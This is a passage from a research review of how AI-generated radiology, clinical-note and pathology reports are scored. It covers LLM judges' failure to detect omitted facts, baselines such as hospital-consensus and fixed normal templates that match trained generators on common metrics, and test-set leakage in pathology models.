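The choice of cases probably explains part of the difference. Cases where the scores conflict are useful for deciding which score to believe, but they aren't typical. Sharma and colleagues also pooled reports from seven generators, so some of a score's correlation could come from separating weak generators from strong ones. Yuan and colleagues' chest reports all came from CT-CHAT, so any correlation had to come from differences among reports by the same generator.

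Corbière and colleagues' test is demanding because every candidate is an edited copy of a good report. GREEN did about as badly on the chest (0.15) as on the abdomen (0.17). Disagreement between the radiologists can't explain these low scores, because their error totals correlated at 0.69. They agreed much less about which errors were significant (0.40).

Both groups were promoting their own scores, and each group's score beat GREEN. RadMatch, which matches the findings in the two reports and grades each difference, reached a correlation of 0.53 on total errors. But when Corbière and colleagues asked the same language model, Gemma 4 31B, to count the significant errors in one step, the correlation was 0.66. A newer language model did much better than GREEN with a simple prompt, so GREEN's weak results seem to come from its particular judge or formula.

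### CRG's negative correlation

Sharma and colleagues found that CRG correlated negatively with experts' judgments in their test. They attribute this to CRG's reliance on labels, which leave out most of what an expert reads. Two features of the test may also have contributed, but this is inferred from the test's design.

Sharma and colleagues used CRG to score single patients but don't explain how they adapted the formula. Hamamci and colleagues calculate its weights from the number of positive labels in a whole test set, and they list avoiding report-level averages among its advantages. If Sharma and colleagues used each patient's own labels instead, a report that misses a patient's only finding and raises no false alarms would score 1/3, the same as an empty report. A report that misses four of another patient's eight findings would score 0.5 (calculated). An expert could easily prefer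 the first report, which has one mistake instead of four. For a patient with none of the 18 findings, the weight requires division by zero, so the formula gives no score.

The other is the selection of cases. If CRG were unrelated to the other seven scores, the cases with the widest disagreements would include many where CRG was high and the others low, or the reverse. Among those cases, CRG would correlate negatively with the other scores, and with the experts too if they tended to agree with the other scores. Sharma and colleagues did find both negative correlations. Repeating the test on randomly chosen cases would show how much of the result comes from selection.

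### The dispute over using GREEN on CT

Hamamci and colleagues argue that GREEN generalizes poorly to CT because it was trained on chest X-ray reports. They offer little evidence for this. They list GREEN scores for four CT report generators, with CT2Rep (0.487) above CT-CHAT (0.436), but have no expert ratings to show that this order is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that GREEN is robust on CT partly because its developers, Ostmeier and colleagues, had tested it on other types of scan. That testing is weak evidence, because it included only 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, and GREEN's count of significant errors was off by an average of 5.3, out of about nine per pair. Further training on 50,000 pairs of reports from several types of scan, including MRI, reduced this to 3.1. Ostmeier and colleagues give no separate result for MRI.

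The name GREEN now also refers to more than one model. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller version on the original chest X-ray data plus 50,000 pairs that include CT, MRI and ultrasound. *Findings-aware Language-Image Pretraining for CT Volume Interpretation* (2026) uses GREEN to compare CT generators but omits GREEN's two error types for comparisons with earlier scans, because the system reads only one scan. GREEN scores from different CT papers may therefore not be comparable.

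A second objection is that GREEN gives credit for normal findings. *RadAgent* (2026) points out that this can also lower a report's score. GREEN weights normal and abnormal findings equally, so a report that concentrates on the abnormal ones can score badly if the reference lists many normal findings.

*Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (2025) shows how much the credit for normal findings can affect scores. Adding stock normal sentences to generated reports raised the average GREEN score from 0.39 to 0.47, and from 0.53 to 0.71 for the pelvis. RaTEScore hardly changed, and BLEU fell from 0.26 to 0.21. Corbière and colleagues found the opposite effect on chest X-rays, where adding five normal statements lowered GREEN by 0.06. CT references probably contain more normal statements for the added sentences to match.

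GREEN also did badly on omissions in Corbière and colleagues' test. Its correlation with the number of missed findings was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. RadFact, which checks whether each statement in one report has support in the other, had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.18. However, omissions made up just 9% of the errors the radiologists listed, and an overall score can't closely track one type of error when others are much more common. A clearer test would remove facts from a report and change nothing else.

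## Tests with facts deliberately removed from clinical notes

Researchers have run that test on visit notes, where a transcript of the consultation can show whether a fact came up. It is harder to set up than a test with planted errors, because a missing fact leaves the checker no statement to look up in the source. The checker instead has to work out from the source what the note should contain, decide which of those facts matter, and search the whole note for each one.

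Language models have struggled with a much simpler version of this task. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and software changes, then gave models both the original and the shortened text and asked which lines were missing. The best model's average F1 was 71%. They also tested three models on finding unrelated lines inserted into the poems and software changes. These models had an F1 of at least 86%, and about 99.5% on the poems, but scored about 57 points lower on missing lines. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which models relate pieces of text to each other, because a gap contains no text to relate to. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised scores considerably, but nobody can mark the gaps in a clinical note without already knowing what is missing. The models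 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Building notes with a known gap

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a clean note and a copy with one error. The consultations are acted or simulated ones from two public collections, plus some that the researchers wrote themselves. Most of the pairs with a missing fact come from the following procedure:

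1. A language model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and gives a supporting quote for each. Three more model calls audit the list.
2. A model corrects the clinician's own note against the transcript and the list, because the original notes contain errors and gaps too. The result is the clean note.
3. A model finds every place where the clean note states a given fact, and a model from another family checks its work.
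4. A program deletes the fact, either everywhere or only at its main statement.
5. Two models from different families check that the deletion worked, that no other fact disappeared and that the note still reads naturally.

The last check rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely. Often the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appear more than once. Fox and colleagues therefore also kept pairs in which some or all of the fact remains. After they set five pairs aside, the test set had 293 omissions. Nothing of the fact remains in 150 of these, a fragment remains in 86, and a full restatement remains elsewhere in the note in 57. For comparison, another 202 pairs have an added or altered statement.

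Each omission also has a severity grade. A "critical" omission could change treatment or create a safety risk, a "supporting" one weakens the record, and a "peripheral" one has no plausible consequence. Without written rules, two language models barely agreed on these grades, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models using a written rubric reached 0.66.

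### Comparing two notes and flagging one

Fox and colleagues measured LLM judges in two ways. Paired discrimination compares a judge's scores for the two notes in a pair:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that can't tell the notes apart scores 0.5. This test gives the judge a clean copy for comparison, which it would never have in a hospital. There it gets a single note and either flags it or doesn't, so the useful figures are the detection rate (the share of flawed notes it flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean notes it flags). Both are needed, since a judge that flagged 40% of notes at random would also detect 40% of omissions.

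The eight judge designs tested all used the same GPT-family model and covered every combination of three choices. The first was whether the judge checked only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note is complete. The second was whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The third was whether it answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered | Paired: omission | Detection, omissions | False alarms |
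|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
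| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The top four rows provide little evidence of whether judges can find omissions, because a note with a fact removed contains nothing false, and a judge that checks only for support has no reason to mark it down. The bottom four rows do test this, and their values are still low, from 0.54 to 0.63. The scored design that answered once gave both notes the same score in 63% of omission pairs. On single notes, the judges that answered yes or no flagged about 40% of notes with an omission but also about a third of the clean ones, while the judges that gave scores flagged few of either.

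The added and altered statements come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so part of the gap could reflect how Fox and colleagues built the pairs. They found little sign of this, as the best judge's gap widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329, when they used only the newest omission pairs. The same judge also scored 0.827 on a separate set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians, so it also detects wrong statements that models didn't plant.

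How badly judges do on single notes depends more on the model. With a Gemini-family model, two of the designs still did far better on added or altered statements (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But the design that scored notes for support and completeness detected 19% to 21% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of at most 4%, which none of the GPT-family designs managed. The improvement may come from the Gemini-family model's reasoning before it answered, which Fox and colleagues couldn't switch off.

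### Remedies that did little

Of the three attempted remedies in the table, asking about completeness raised both detection and false alarms, using a score lowered both, and asking eight times changed paired discrimination slightly.

A fourth approach was to change the wording of the judge's prompt. Fox and colleagues tested a judge from their own company's production system, whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%, while an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. With all three prompts, the judge wrongly flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

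They also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination in the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower in new ones. Another gained 0.4 points in new consultations, which is well within the noise.

These results apply to judges that had to answer briefly, without reasoning first. An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. This prompt did no better than the others under the short-answer limit, but it became the best detector in the study when the judge could reason first. Fox and colleagues did not run a search that allowed reasoning from the start, which might have found an even better prompt.

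### Checking one fact at a time

The paper's own fix replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact. In one call, a model lists about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. An audit then removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity. The judge checks whether each remaining fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

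That last rule matters because one missing fact barely changes the share of facts covered, as in a long report. The share averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission, so a threshold can hardly separate them. On consultations held back for testing, the rule detected 20.6% of omissions with 2.1% false alarms. Using the same verdicts, a threshold on the share detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

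The GEPA prompt does the listing and checking in one call and returns a score. Notes scoring below 10 are flagged.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, added or altered | 0.661 | 0.978 |
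| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact, its severity and the transcript quote | A score |

Both are clear improvements, but both miss most omissions. At these rates, if 300 of 1,000 notes lacked a fact, the pipeline would catch 74 of them and raise 19 false alarms, and the single prompt would catch 111 and raise 43 (calculated). The difference in detection is statistically reliable, but the difference in false alarms is based on three notes for the pipeline and seven for the prompt, and could easily be chance. Fox and colleagues also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, although the pipeline's rule caught a slightly higher share (27.8%) of the omissions they hadn't used to choose it. The pipeline is poor at spotting added or altered statements because an invented fact doesn't make any listed fact disappear, so it needs a second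 judge.

The reasons these methods work are less clear. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate verdicts on each fact raised it to 0.786, so most of the gain came from answering fact by fact. The evidence for the single prompt, which tells the judge to list facts, is weaker, because a plain prompt that asked only about support and completeness did equally well when allowed to reason (0.670 against 0.669). The single prompt's better ranking of pairs may therefore come from reasoning rather than from the instruction to list facts. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain prompt would also give clean notes the full 10 points, which the flagging rule depends on.

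Another objection is that the pipeline repeats the way the benchmark was made, since both list the transcript's facts and check the note against them. Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored about as well (0.801). The pipeline therefore probably doesn't benefit from sharing a model with the benchmark. But the simpler method also lists the transcript's facts, so its score can't show that a clinician would call the same notes deficient. No outside clinician has labelled the omissions, which Fox and colleagues call the main open question about the benchmark.

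### One fact, removed in two ways

Fox and colleagues trace one critical examination finding that appears twice in the clean note. Suppose it is a positive Murphy's sign, pain when pressed below the right ribs, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder. It appears under "Examination" and again under "Impression" as a reason for the diagnosis.

If both statements are removed, the best ordinary judge still passes the note, since everything left in it is true. The pipeline lists the sign as critical, finds no mention of it and flags the note, naming the sign. In the traced case, a physician who didn't know either judge's verdict agreed that the finding was missing. With the single prompt, the model would have to identify the omission as it reasoned and deduct a point, as it did for 80 of the 150 complete removals. The score alone wouldn't show which fact was missing.

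If a sign is deleted from "Examination" but still appears under "Impression", neither method is likely to catch the omission. The pipeline checks whether the note records the sign, finds it under "Impression" and marks it present. It caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the single prompt caught four.

These are debatable failures, since the information is still in the note. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving mention is under a different heading in 55 of 61 such pairs, so a doctor who reads only the examination section will be misled. However, in 37 of the 61 it is in the assessment and plan, which the next doctor is likely to read. Leaving these pairs out would raise detection to 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt (calculated). Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, but haven't tried it.

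### Real notes and the company behind the study

On 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, which draft visit notes from recordings, the same flagging rules produced more false alarms. The rate rose to 22% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt. Some of these alarms may be correct, because the notes counted as clean had been checked less thoroughly than the benchmark's. With its threshold reset on the scribe notes, the single prompt detected 32% of notes with a verified omission at a 5% false-alarm rate. A buyer would have to reset the threshold for each product. Of the 45 flags the pipeline raised on notes with a verified omission, 34 matched the omission that reviewers had found, based on a rough comparison of the wording.

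Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed the pipeline themselves. The physician who checked the pipeline's decisions is also the study's lead author. He sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, without knowing which decision came from which. An outside clinician checked the severity rubric, but nobody outside the team has checked the judges' decisions. However, Fox and colleagues report that their company's production judge is close to chance on omissions (0.518) and that a prompt that costs a tenth as much as their pipeline detects more. They have also released the prompts and benchmark judgments, so others can repeat the analysis. They cite independent support for their main finding from DeLucia and colleagues, who found that LLM judges of completeness do little better than chance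 on medical chatbot answers.

### Omissions from hospital-course summaries

A transcript contains a few dozen facts worth recording, but a hospital stay can produce hundreds of sentences, most of which don't belong in a summary. Finding omissions in the summary therefore depends much more on knowing what matters. The system in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) learns what matters from doctors' past choices. It checks the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

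GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one hospital with the doctor's summary of each admission, and labelled each sentence as directly stated, indirectly reflected or absent. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a doctor would use. To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the patient's notes, keeps the top 100, and has a language model judge whether the summary covers each one. The uncovered sentences are candidate omissions. A check costs $0.03 to $0.13 and takes under 20 seconds on average.

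Lin and colleagues compared this pipeline with one that has GPT-5-mini rate the importance of each sentence. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 candidates from each pipeline, up to ten for each of 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which pipeline had produced each candidate.

| Clinically meaningful omission? | OmitEHR | LLM rates importance |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians said yes | 71 | 17 |
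| Only one said yes | 70 | 66 |
| Both said no | 109 | 167 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.18 |

At least one clinician accepted 141 of OmitEHR's candidates, against 83 for the other pipeline. Almost all of this difference comes from candidates that both clinicians accepted, because the number that only one clinician accepted was nearly the same for both pipelines. OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians accepted in 24 of the 25 summaries. The two pipelines did about equally well on the top-ranked candidate in each summary, so OmitEHR's advantage comes from lower-ranked candidates.

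The review shows how often the candidates were right, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed, which could be many. Its top 100 sentences contain on average only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had linked to the doctor's summary, and it can't report the omission of a fact that appears only outside those 100. OmitEHR also learns doctors' habits, so it will learn to ignore important facts that they routinely leave out. The clinicians saw no decoy candidates, such as facts that the summary already covered, so the review can't show how readily they would accept a wrong candidate. An AI-written explanation of each candidate's background may also have influenced them.

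### Disagreement about what counts as an omission

Even with the complete notes, the two clinicians disagreed on 28% of OmitEHR's candidates and 26% of the other pipeline's. The kappa of 0.18 is low partly because both clinicians rejected most of the other pipeline's candidates, which makes agreement by chance more likely. They usually rejected a candidate because the fact was unimportant, and less often because the summary already contained it.

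The physician in Fox and colleagues' study also disagreed with the automatic severity grades. Of ten facts the pipeline had flagged as critical, he graded only one as critical when he didn't know the pipeline's grade, and six after looking at the context again. He considered all ten clinically relevant. Clinicians may therefore find it easier to agree that a fact matters than to agree on how much.

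Studies of omission detectors are therefore hard to compare. The same OmitEHR system is right 28% of the time if both clinicians must agree and 56% if one is enough. Fox and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an omission as the loss of a fact that the transcript establishes, but a concise note can properly leave out some of those facts.

### Whether human reviewers miss omissions too

Weak automatic checks matter more if doctors also overlook missing facts, and the closest evidence suggests they often do. In a 2025 study, Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and had primary care physicians review them. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Fox and colleagues report that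 the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

The weakness with omissions may therefore be specific to language models, which are good at spotting wrong statements but bad at noticing missing ones, whereas these physicians did poorly on both. The comparison is limited, though, because a reply to a patient is much shorter than a visit note, and the physicians didn't have the source document beside them. Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on their own notes. In other studies they found, human detection rates were as high as 92%, mostly on easier tasks. Hospitals that rely on the signing doctor to catch what an AI scribe leaves out have little evidence that this works.

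## Pathology reports scored against baselines that barely use the slide

Another way to test a score is to apply it to text produced with little or no diagnostic reading of the image, such as another patient's report, a fixed normal report, or the output of a language model that never received the image. If this text scores about as well as the output of a system that receives the image, a high score is not evidence that the system can read images. The program that called every CT scan normal was one such control, but it produced only labels. Controls that produce whole reports can also test text-overlap scores.

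Khan, Sumon and colleagues (2026) ran several such controls for pathology in *CLASP*, a preprint that also presents their own report generator of that name. They used PathText-BRCA, a benchmark drawn from the breast cancer cases in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data from many hospitals. Each case pairs a slide with the pathologist's report. The benchmark has 792 patients for training, 85 for validation and 92 for testing.

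### Typical reports from the right hospital

The simplest control requires no training. It takes a group of reports from the training set and picks the most typical one, meaning the one with the highest average BLEU against the others. Khan and colleagues varied only how they chose the group. The scores are BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words.

| Group of training reports | BLEU-4, validation | BLEU-4, test |
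|---|---|---|
| 30 random reports from the patient's hospital | 0.129 | 0.135 |
| The same, with a second random draw | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| 30 from the patient's hospital that best match the patient's true findings | 0.123 | 0.136 |
| 30 from any hospital that best match the patient's true findings | 0.096 | 0.113 |
| 30 from the patients with the most similar slides | 0.117 | 0.120 |

A typical report from the right hospital scores higher than one chosen for having the right findings. Within a hospital, choosing by findings changes the score about as much as drawing another 30 reports at random. BiGen, which generates reports from the slide, also has a published score of 0.135, and the best published score on this benchmark is 0.144.

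The likely reason is that each hospital has its own format and stock phrases. On the test set, the average BLEU-4 between two reports is 0.080 if they come from the same hospital and 0.030 if they come from different hospitals.

In this experiment the program was given each patient's hospital, which a report generator normally isn't. But a generator can infer it from the slide. Khan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the average of each slide's tile features, and it identified the correct hospital for 92.4% of test slides, compared with 15.2% for always guessing the most common hospital. This is probably because laboratories prepare and scan slides differently.

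A second version of the control therefore needs only the slide. It finds the most similar training slide, assumes the patient comes from the same hospital (correct for 82.6% of test patients), and returns that hospital's most typical report. All patients assigned to the same hospital get the same report, whatever their tumour looks like.

This "hospital consensus" scored 0.132, above MI-Gen (0.127) and HistGen (0.087), two published generators that Khan and colleagues retrained on the same data. It also had the highest METEOR of all the methods they ran. It came first on the ranking score of REG 2025, a public challenge for pathology reports, even though that score also counts medical keywords and similarity of meaning.

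CLASP scored 0.143, ahead of the hospital consensus in a paired test. The test set is small, though, and the 95% interval for its score runs from 0.128 to 0.154. CLASP is also designed to use the shortcut, because it takes the length and sentence order of each report from the reports of patients with similar slides, who usually come from the same hospital.

Length alone accounts for much of its lead. Without this guidance, the same network wrote about 109 words per report, against 149 for pathologists, and scored 0.111. At that length the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 149/109), or about 0.69 (calculated). When Khan and colleagues stopped the network from ending its reports early, the score rose to 0.138. The extra text was of little value, since on the validation set the network's words after the hundredth matched the reference about as rarely as another patient's report did.

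BLEU also barely changes when a report's findings improve. Khan and colleagues took a retrieved report from another patient and edited it by rule. They deleted sentences with findings that CLASP's slide classifier had not detected and added sentences for findings it had detected. F1, pooled over 20 findings, rose from 0.39 to 0.50. BLEU-4 went from 0.108 to 0.111, a difference well within chance, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.285 to 0.274. The F1 comparison somewhat favours the edited reports, because the program that extracted findings for the score had also supplied the classifier's training labels. But the edited reports also agreed better with patients' clinical records on tumour type, a comparison that doesn't use that program.

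How far this extends beyond breast cancer is less clear. On a lung cancer set with 44 test patients, the report from the most similar slide scored higher than CLASP on METEOR (0.196 against 0.152) but lower on BLEU-4 (0.095 against 0.128). Khan and colleagues give no hospital-consensus score for the lung set, so we can't tell whether the same shortcut works there.

### A language model without the slide

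For another control, Khan and colleagues trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the reports alone. Given no image and the same prompt each time, it wrote the same report for all 92 test patients. Its average BLEU-4 over three training runs was 0.079. The same language model scored 0.078 with one set of slide features and 0.079 with another.

The models with slide features wrote between 17 and 74 different reports for the 92 patients, so the slide affected the text, but it didn't raise the score. A BLEU-4 of 0.08 on this benchmark is achievable without any information about the patient. Large models may still be able to learn to read slides, since 792 training reports is very few for a model of this size.

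Scoring by findings has a similar weakness. If every report lists the four most common findings (invasive ductal carcinoma, ductal carcinoma in situ, lymph-node metastasis and a grade 2 tumour), the pooled F1 on the test set is 0.403, against 0.432 for CLASP's network without its planning steps. On the validation set, the fixed list did better than the network (0.437 against 0.410). CLASP's slide classifier reached 0.499 on the test set, so the slides do contain more information, but the network's reports left out much of what the classifier could detect.

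### Checking reports against patients' records

All of these scores compare the text with the pathologist's report, so text scores higher when it resembles a report. TCGA also has a separate clinical record for each patient, which allows a more direct check. Khan and colleagues compared reports with this record on seven variables: tumour type, tumour size, lymph-node status, whether the tumour reaches the edge of the removed tissue (the margin), and the status of three receptors (estrogen, progesterone and HER2). The receptors are proteins on or in the tumour cells, and doctors use their status to help choose drugs.

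A language model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, read each report and answered one multiple-choice question per variable without seeing the record. It could also answer "not stated". Khan and colleagues calculated two scores from the answers:

- **Macro-F1** is the F1 for each possible value, such as receptor-positive and receptor-negative, averaged with equal weight for each value and then over the seven variables. "Not stated" counts as a miss.
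- **The contradiction rate** is the share of patients whose report gives a value that conflicts with the record, averaged over the variables. "Not stated" doesn't count as a contradiction.

| Reports | BLEU-4 | Macro-F1 | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists' reports | – | 0.515 | 0.052 |
| CLASP | 0.143 | 0.328 | 0.232 |
| Hospital consensus | 0.132 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| MI-Gen | 0.127 | 0.259 | 0.108 |
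| Report from the most similar slide | 0.107 | 0.305 | 0.163 |
| Language model with slide features (TITAN) | 0.078 | 0.175 | 0.152 |
| Language model without the slide | 0.079 | 0.233 | 0.291 |

The pathologists' macro-F1 of 0.515 is a useful comparison. Khan and colleagues call the pathologists' scores the ceiling of this check, but a generator could in principle exceed them. Pathologists score so low mainly because their reports often leave variables out. For example, only 39% give the estrogen receptor status. When a report states a variable, the language model's answer agrees with the record in 84% to 96% of cases, depending on the variable. The disagreements include both reading errors and real differences between report and record. This reliability check covered only pathologists' reports, so the model may misread generated text more often.

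The hospital consensus has the highest macro-F1 of any method tested, even though it gives every patient at a hospital the same report. It also contradicts the record about five times as often as pathologists do. For example, if 80% of patients are estrogen receptor-positive and every report says "positive", F1 is 0.89 for the positive value and 0 for the negative one, so macro-F1 is 0.44 (calculated). The pathologists' reports score only 0.51 on this variable, because most of them don't mention it. But the fixed statement is wrong for 20% of patients, while the pathologists' reports contradict the record for 2%.

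The contradiction rate has the opposite weakness, since an empty report would get a perfect score of zero. MI-Gen has the lowest rate of the generators in the table, largely because it seldom mentions the receptors. It states each one in only 19% to 22% of its reports and contradicts the record in 7%, so about a third of its receptor statements are wrong (calculated).

Therefore, neither number is safe to use alone. It is more informative to report how often a text states a variable and how often the stated value is right, and to separate variables the slide can show from those it can't.

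### Statements that the slide can't support

The slides in this benchmark are stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine stain, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. H&E shows the shape and arrangement of the cells, which is enough for a pathologist to identify most tumour types, but it doesn't show whether the cells have a particular receptor. For that, the laboratory stains another section with antibodies (immunohistochemistry) or, for HER2, may count copies of the gene, and the pathologist adds the results to the report. Lymph nodes and margins are separate specimens or come from other parts of the tissue.

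A generator trained on such reports will learn to write receptor results, although it receives only the H&E slide. Any result it writes is therefore a hallucination, even if it happens to be right. Scoring its output against the pathologist's report gives credit for every lucky guess. The closest equivalent in chest X-ray reporting is a generated report that describes changes since an earlier scan the system never received.

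Khan and colleagues split their results accordingly. The last two columns are averages over the three receptors, the lymph nodes and the margin.

| Reports | Tumour type: stated | Tumour type: correct when stated | Not determined by the slide: stated | Not determined by the slide: correct when stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists' reports | 74% | 90% | 48% | 91% |
| CLASP | 88% | 85% | 65% | 60% |
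| Hospital consensus | 89% | 78% | 62% | 59% |
| Language model with slide features (TITAN) | 54% | 75% | 38% | 70% |

CLASP identifies tumour type correctly more often than the hospital consensus does, and this is a variable where reading the slide should help. It is no better on the other five variables. The overall macro-F1 doesn't show this difference and is slightly higher for the hospital consensus. CLASP also states those five variables more often than pathologists do, partly because its final training stage rewards overlap with real reports.

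The same pattern appears with the side of the body. Nothing on a slide shows whether it came from the left or the right breast, yet CLASP names both sides in 67 of its 92 test reports, while pathologists do so in 12. Khan and colleagues explain that a report naming both sides always matches the side in the reference.

The slide offers some clues to receptor status. A classifier that used only slide features separated estrogen receptor-negative tumours from positive ones with an AUC of 0.85, meaning that, given one tumour of each kind, it would rank them correctly 85% of the time. For HER2 the AUC was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Part of this performance could come from recognizing the hospital, since the classifier used the same average features that identify it. Even a good prediction is different from a test result, though. An oncologist who reads "estrogen receptor positive" in a pathology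 report understands that the laboratory has measured the receptor, and may prescribe hormone treatment because of it.

### Test reports in the training data

A system can also score well without reading the slide if its training data included the test patients' reports. SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA are publicly released language models for whole-slide images, trained on data built from TCGA reports. Khan and colleagues matched patient identifiers and found 75 of the 92 test patients in SlideChat's training data and all 92 in WSI-LLaVA's. They also found 75 of the 92 among the training cases in a public data split used for another generator, SCOUT.

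The overlap doesn't prove that these models memorized the reports. Khan and colleagues didn't score the released models, so their study can't show how much the overlap would raise those models' scores. They retrained SlideChat's architecture from scratch on the benchmark's own training patients, and it scored 0.079. That low score is weak evidence about the released version, which was trained on far more data. A fair test of the released version would need reports from outside TCGA.

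A subtler leak comes from how developers choose which version of a model to report. The public code for MI-Gen, BiGen and HistGen scores the model on the test set repeatedly during training and records the best result. The papers don't make clear whether they report that result or the one from the version chosen on validation data. The choice could matter a lot. When Khan and colleagues logged test scores during a training run of their own network, BLEU-4 ranged from 0.079 to 0.121 over 18 checks, while the published scores of MI-Gen and BiGen differ by only 0.020.

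### Fixed normal reports for CT

Corbière and colleagues ran a similar control on four CT collections. For each collection, they built a template from the training reports that described the patient as normal, and used it as the report for every patient. They then compared the templates with 13 CT models, using their own score, RadMatch, to count clinically significant errors. Not every model ran on every collection, which left 41 comparisons. In 38 of them, the model's reports contained significantly more errors than the template. Only two models made fewer errors than the template, both on CT-RATE, where NV-Reason-CT averaged 1.67 errors per report and nnFoundationViT 1.91, against 2.11 for the template.

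ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GREEN all rank the template first on CT-RATE, ahead of the two models that make fewer significant errors. A developer who used any of these scores would prefer a text that can't report any disease. The same scores also rank the template first on CTRG-Chest, another chest collection, but so does RadMatch. That ranking may be fair, because the models report more false findings than correct ones.

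Label F1 ranks the template last on both chest collections, but it rewards reporting every finding in every patient. Counting errors can instead favor a system that reports nothing, because an empty report contains no false findings. On CT-RATE, an empty report has 2.09 significant errors, slightly fewer than the template. A system should therefore have to beat several simple baselines, chosen to exploit different weaknesses in the scores.

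Individual errors suggest that some models report findings that are common in their training data, regardless of what the scan shows. CT-CHAT mentions atelectasis in 57% of the CT-RATE cases where the radiologist did, and in 49% of those where the radiologist didn't. The Merlin model reports a hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those from patients whose reference report describes a prostate.

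Corbière and colleagues point out that the comparison relies on the reference report, so a model's "false" finding could be a real one that the radiologist left out. Such omissions are unlikely to explain the whole result. On two of the collections, even the best-placed model would match the template only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported findings were not errors. The template is also hard to beat on chest X-rays, though less so, as six of 30 comparisons favoured the model.

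Some CT models often repeat the same report. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* that CT-CHAT gave the same normal report for 28.9% of CT-RATE test cases. For SAMF, another CT generator, the figure was 20.8%. The most common template among radiologists' reports covered only 0.8%.

Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also had a language model write reports from five retrieved examples. Choosing the examples by their similarity to the scan gave a ROUGE-L of 0.347 and an average F1 of 0.446 over 18 findings. Also using a classifier's predicted findings to choose them lowered ROUGE-L to 0.298 and raised F1 to 0.486. This resembles the breast cancer result, where the examples that best matched the reference's wording weren't the ones that best matched its findings. However, the F1 comparison is biased towards the second method, because the classifier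 was trained on the same 18 labels.

Some generators now also include retrieval as a standard step, which makes the control easy to run. *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with the report of another patient whose scan looks similar. It then edits that report using the answers to a series of questions about the new scan. The unedited report is the natural baseline for such a system, and only improvement over it can count as evidence that the later steps use the scan.

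## Model comparisons where text-overlap and clinical-content scores disagree

Most papers on report generation score each system with several metrics, and the best system often depends on the metric. Metrics disagree because they measure different things, though the disagreement may also be due to chance when the systems' scores are close. Deciding which metric ranks the systems correctly takes outside evidence, such as expert ratings, an independent record, or at least individual reports with obvious errors.

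### A score built from pathology fields

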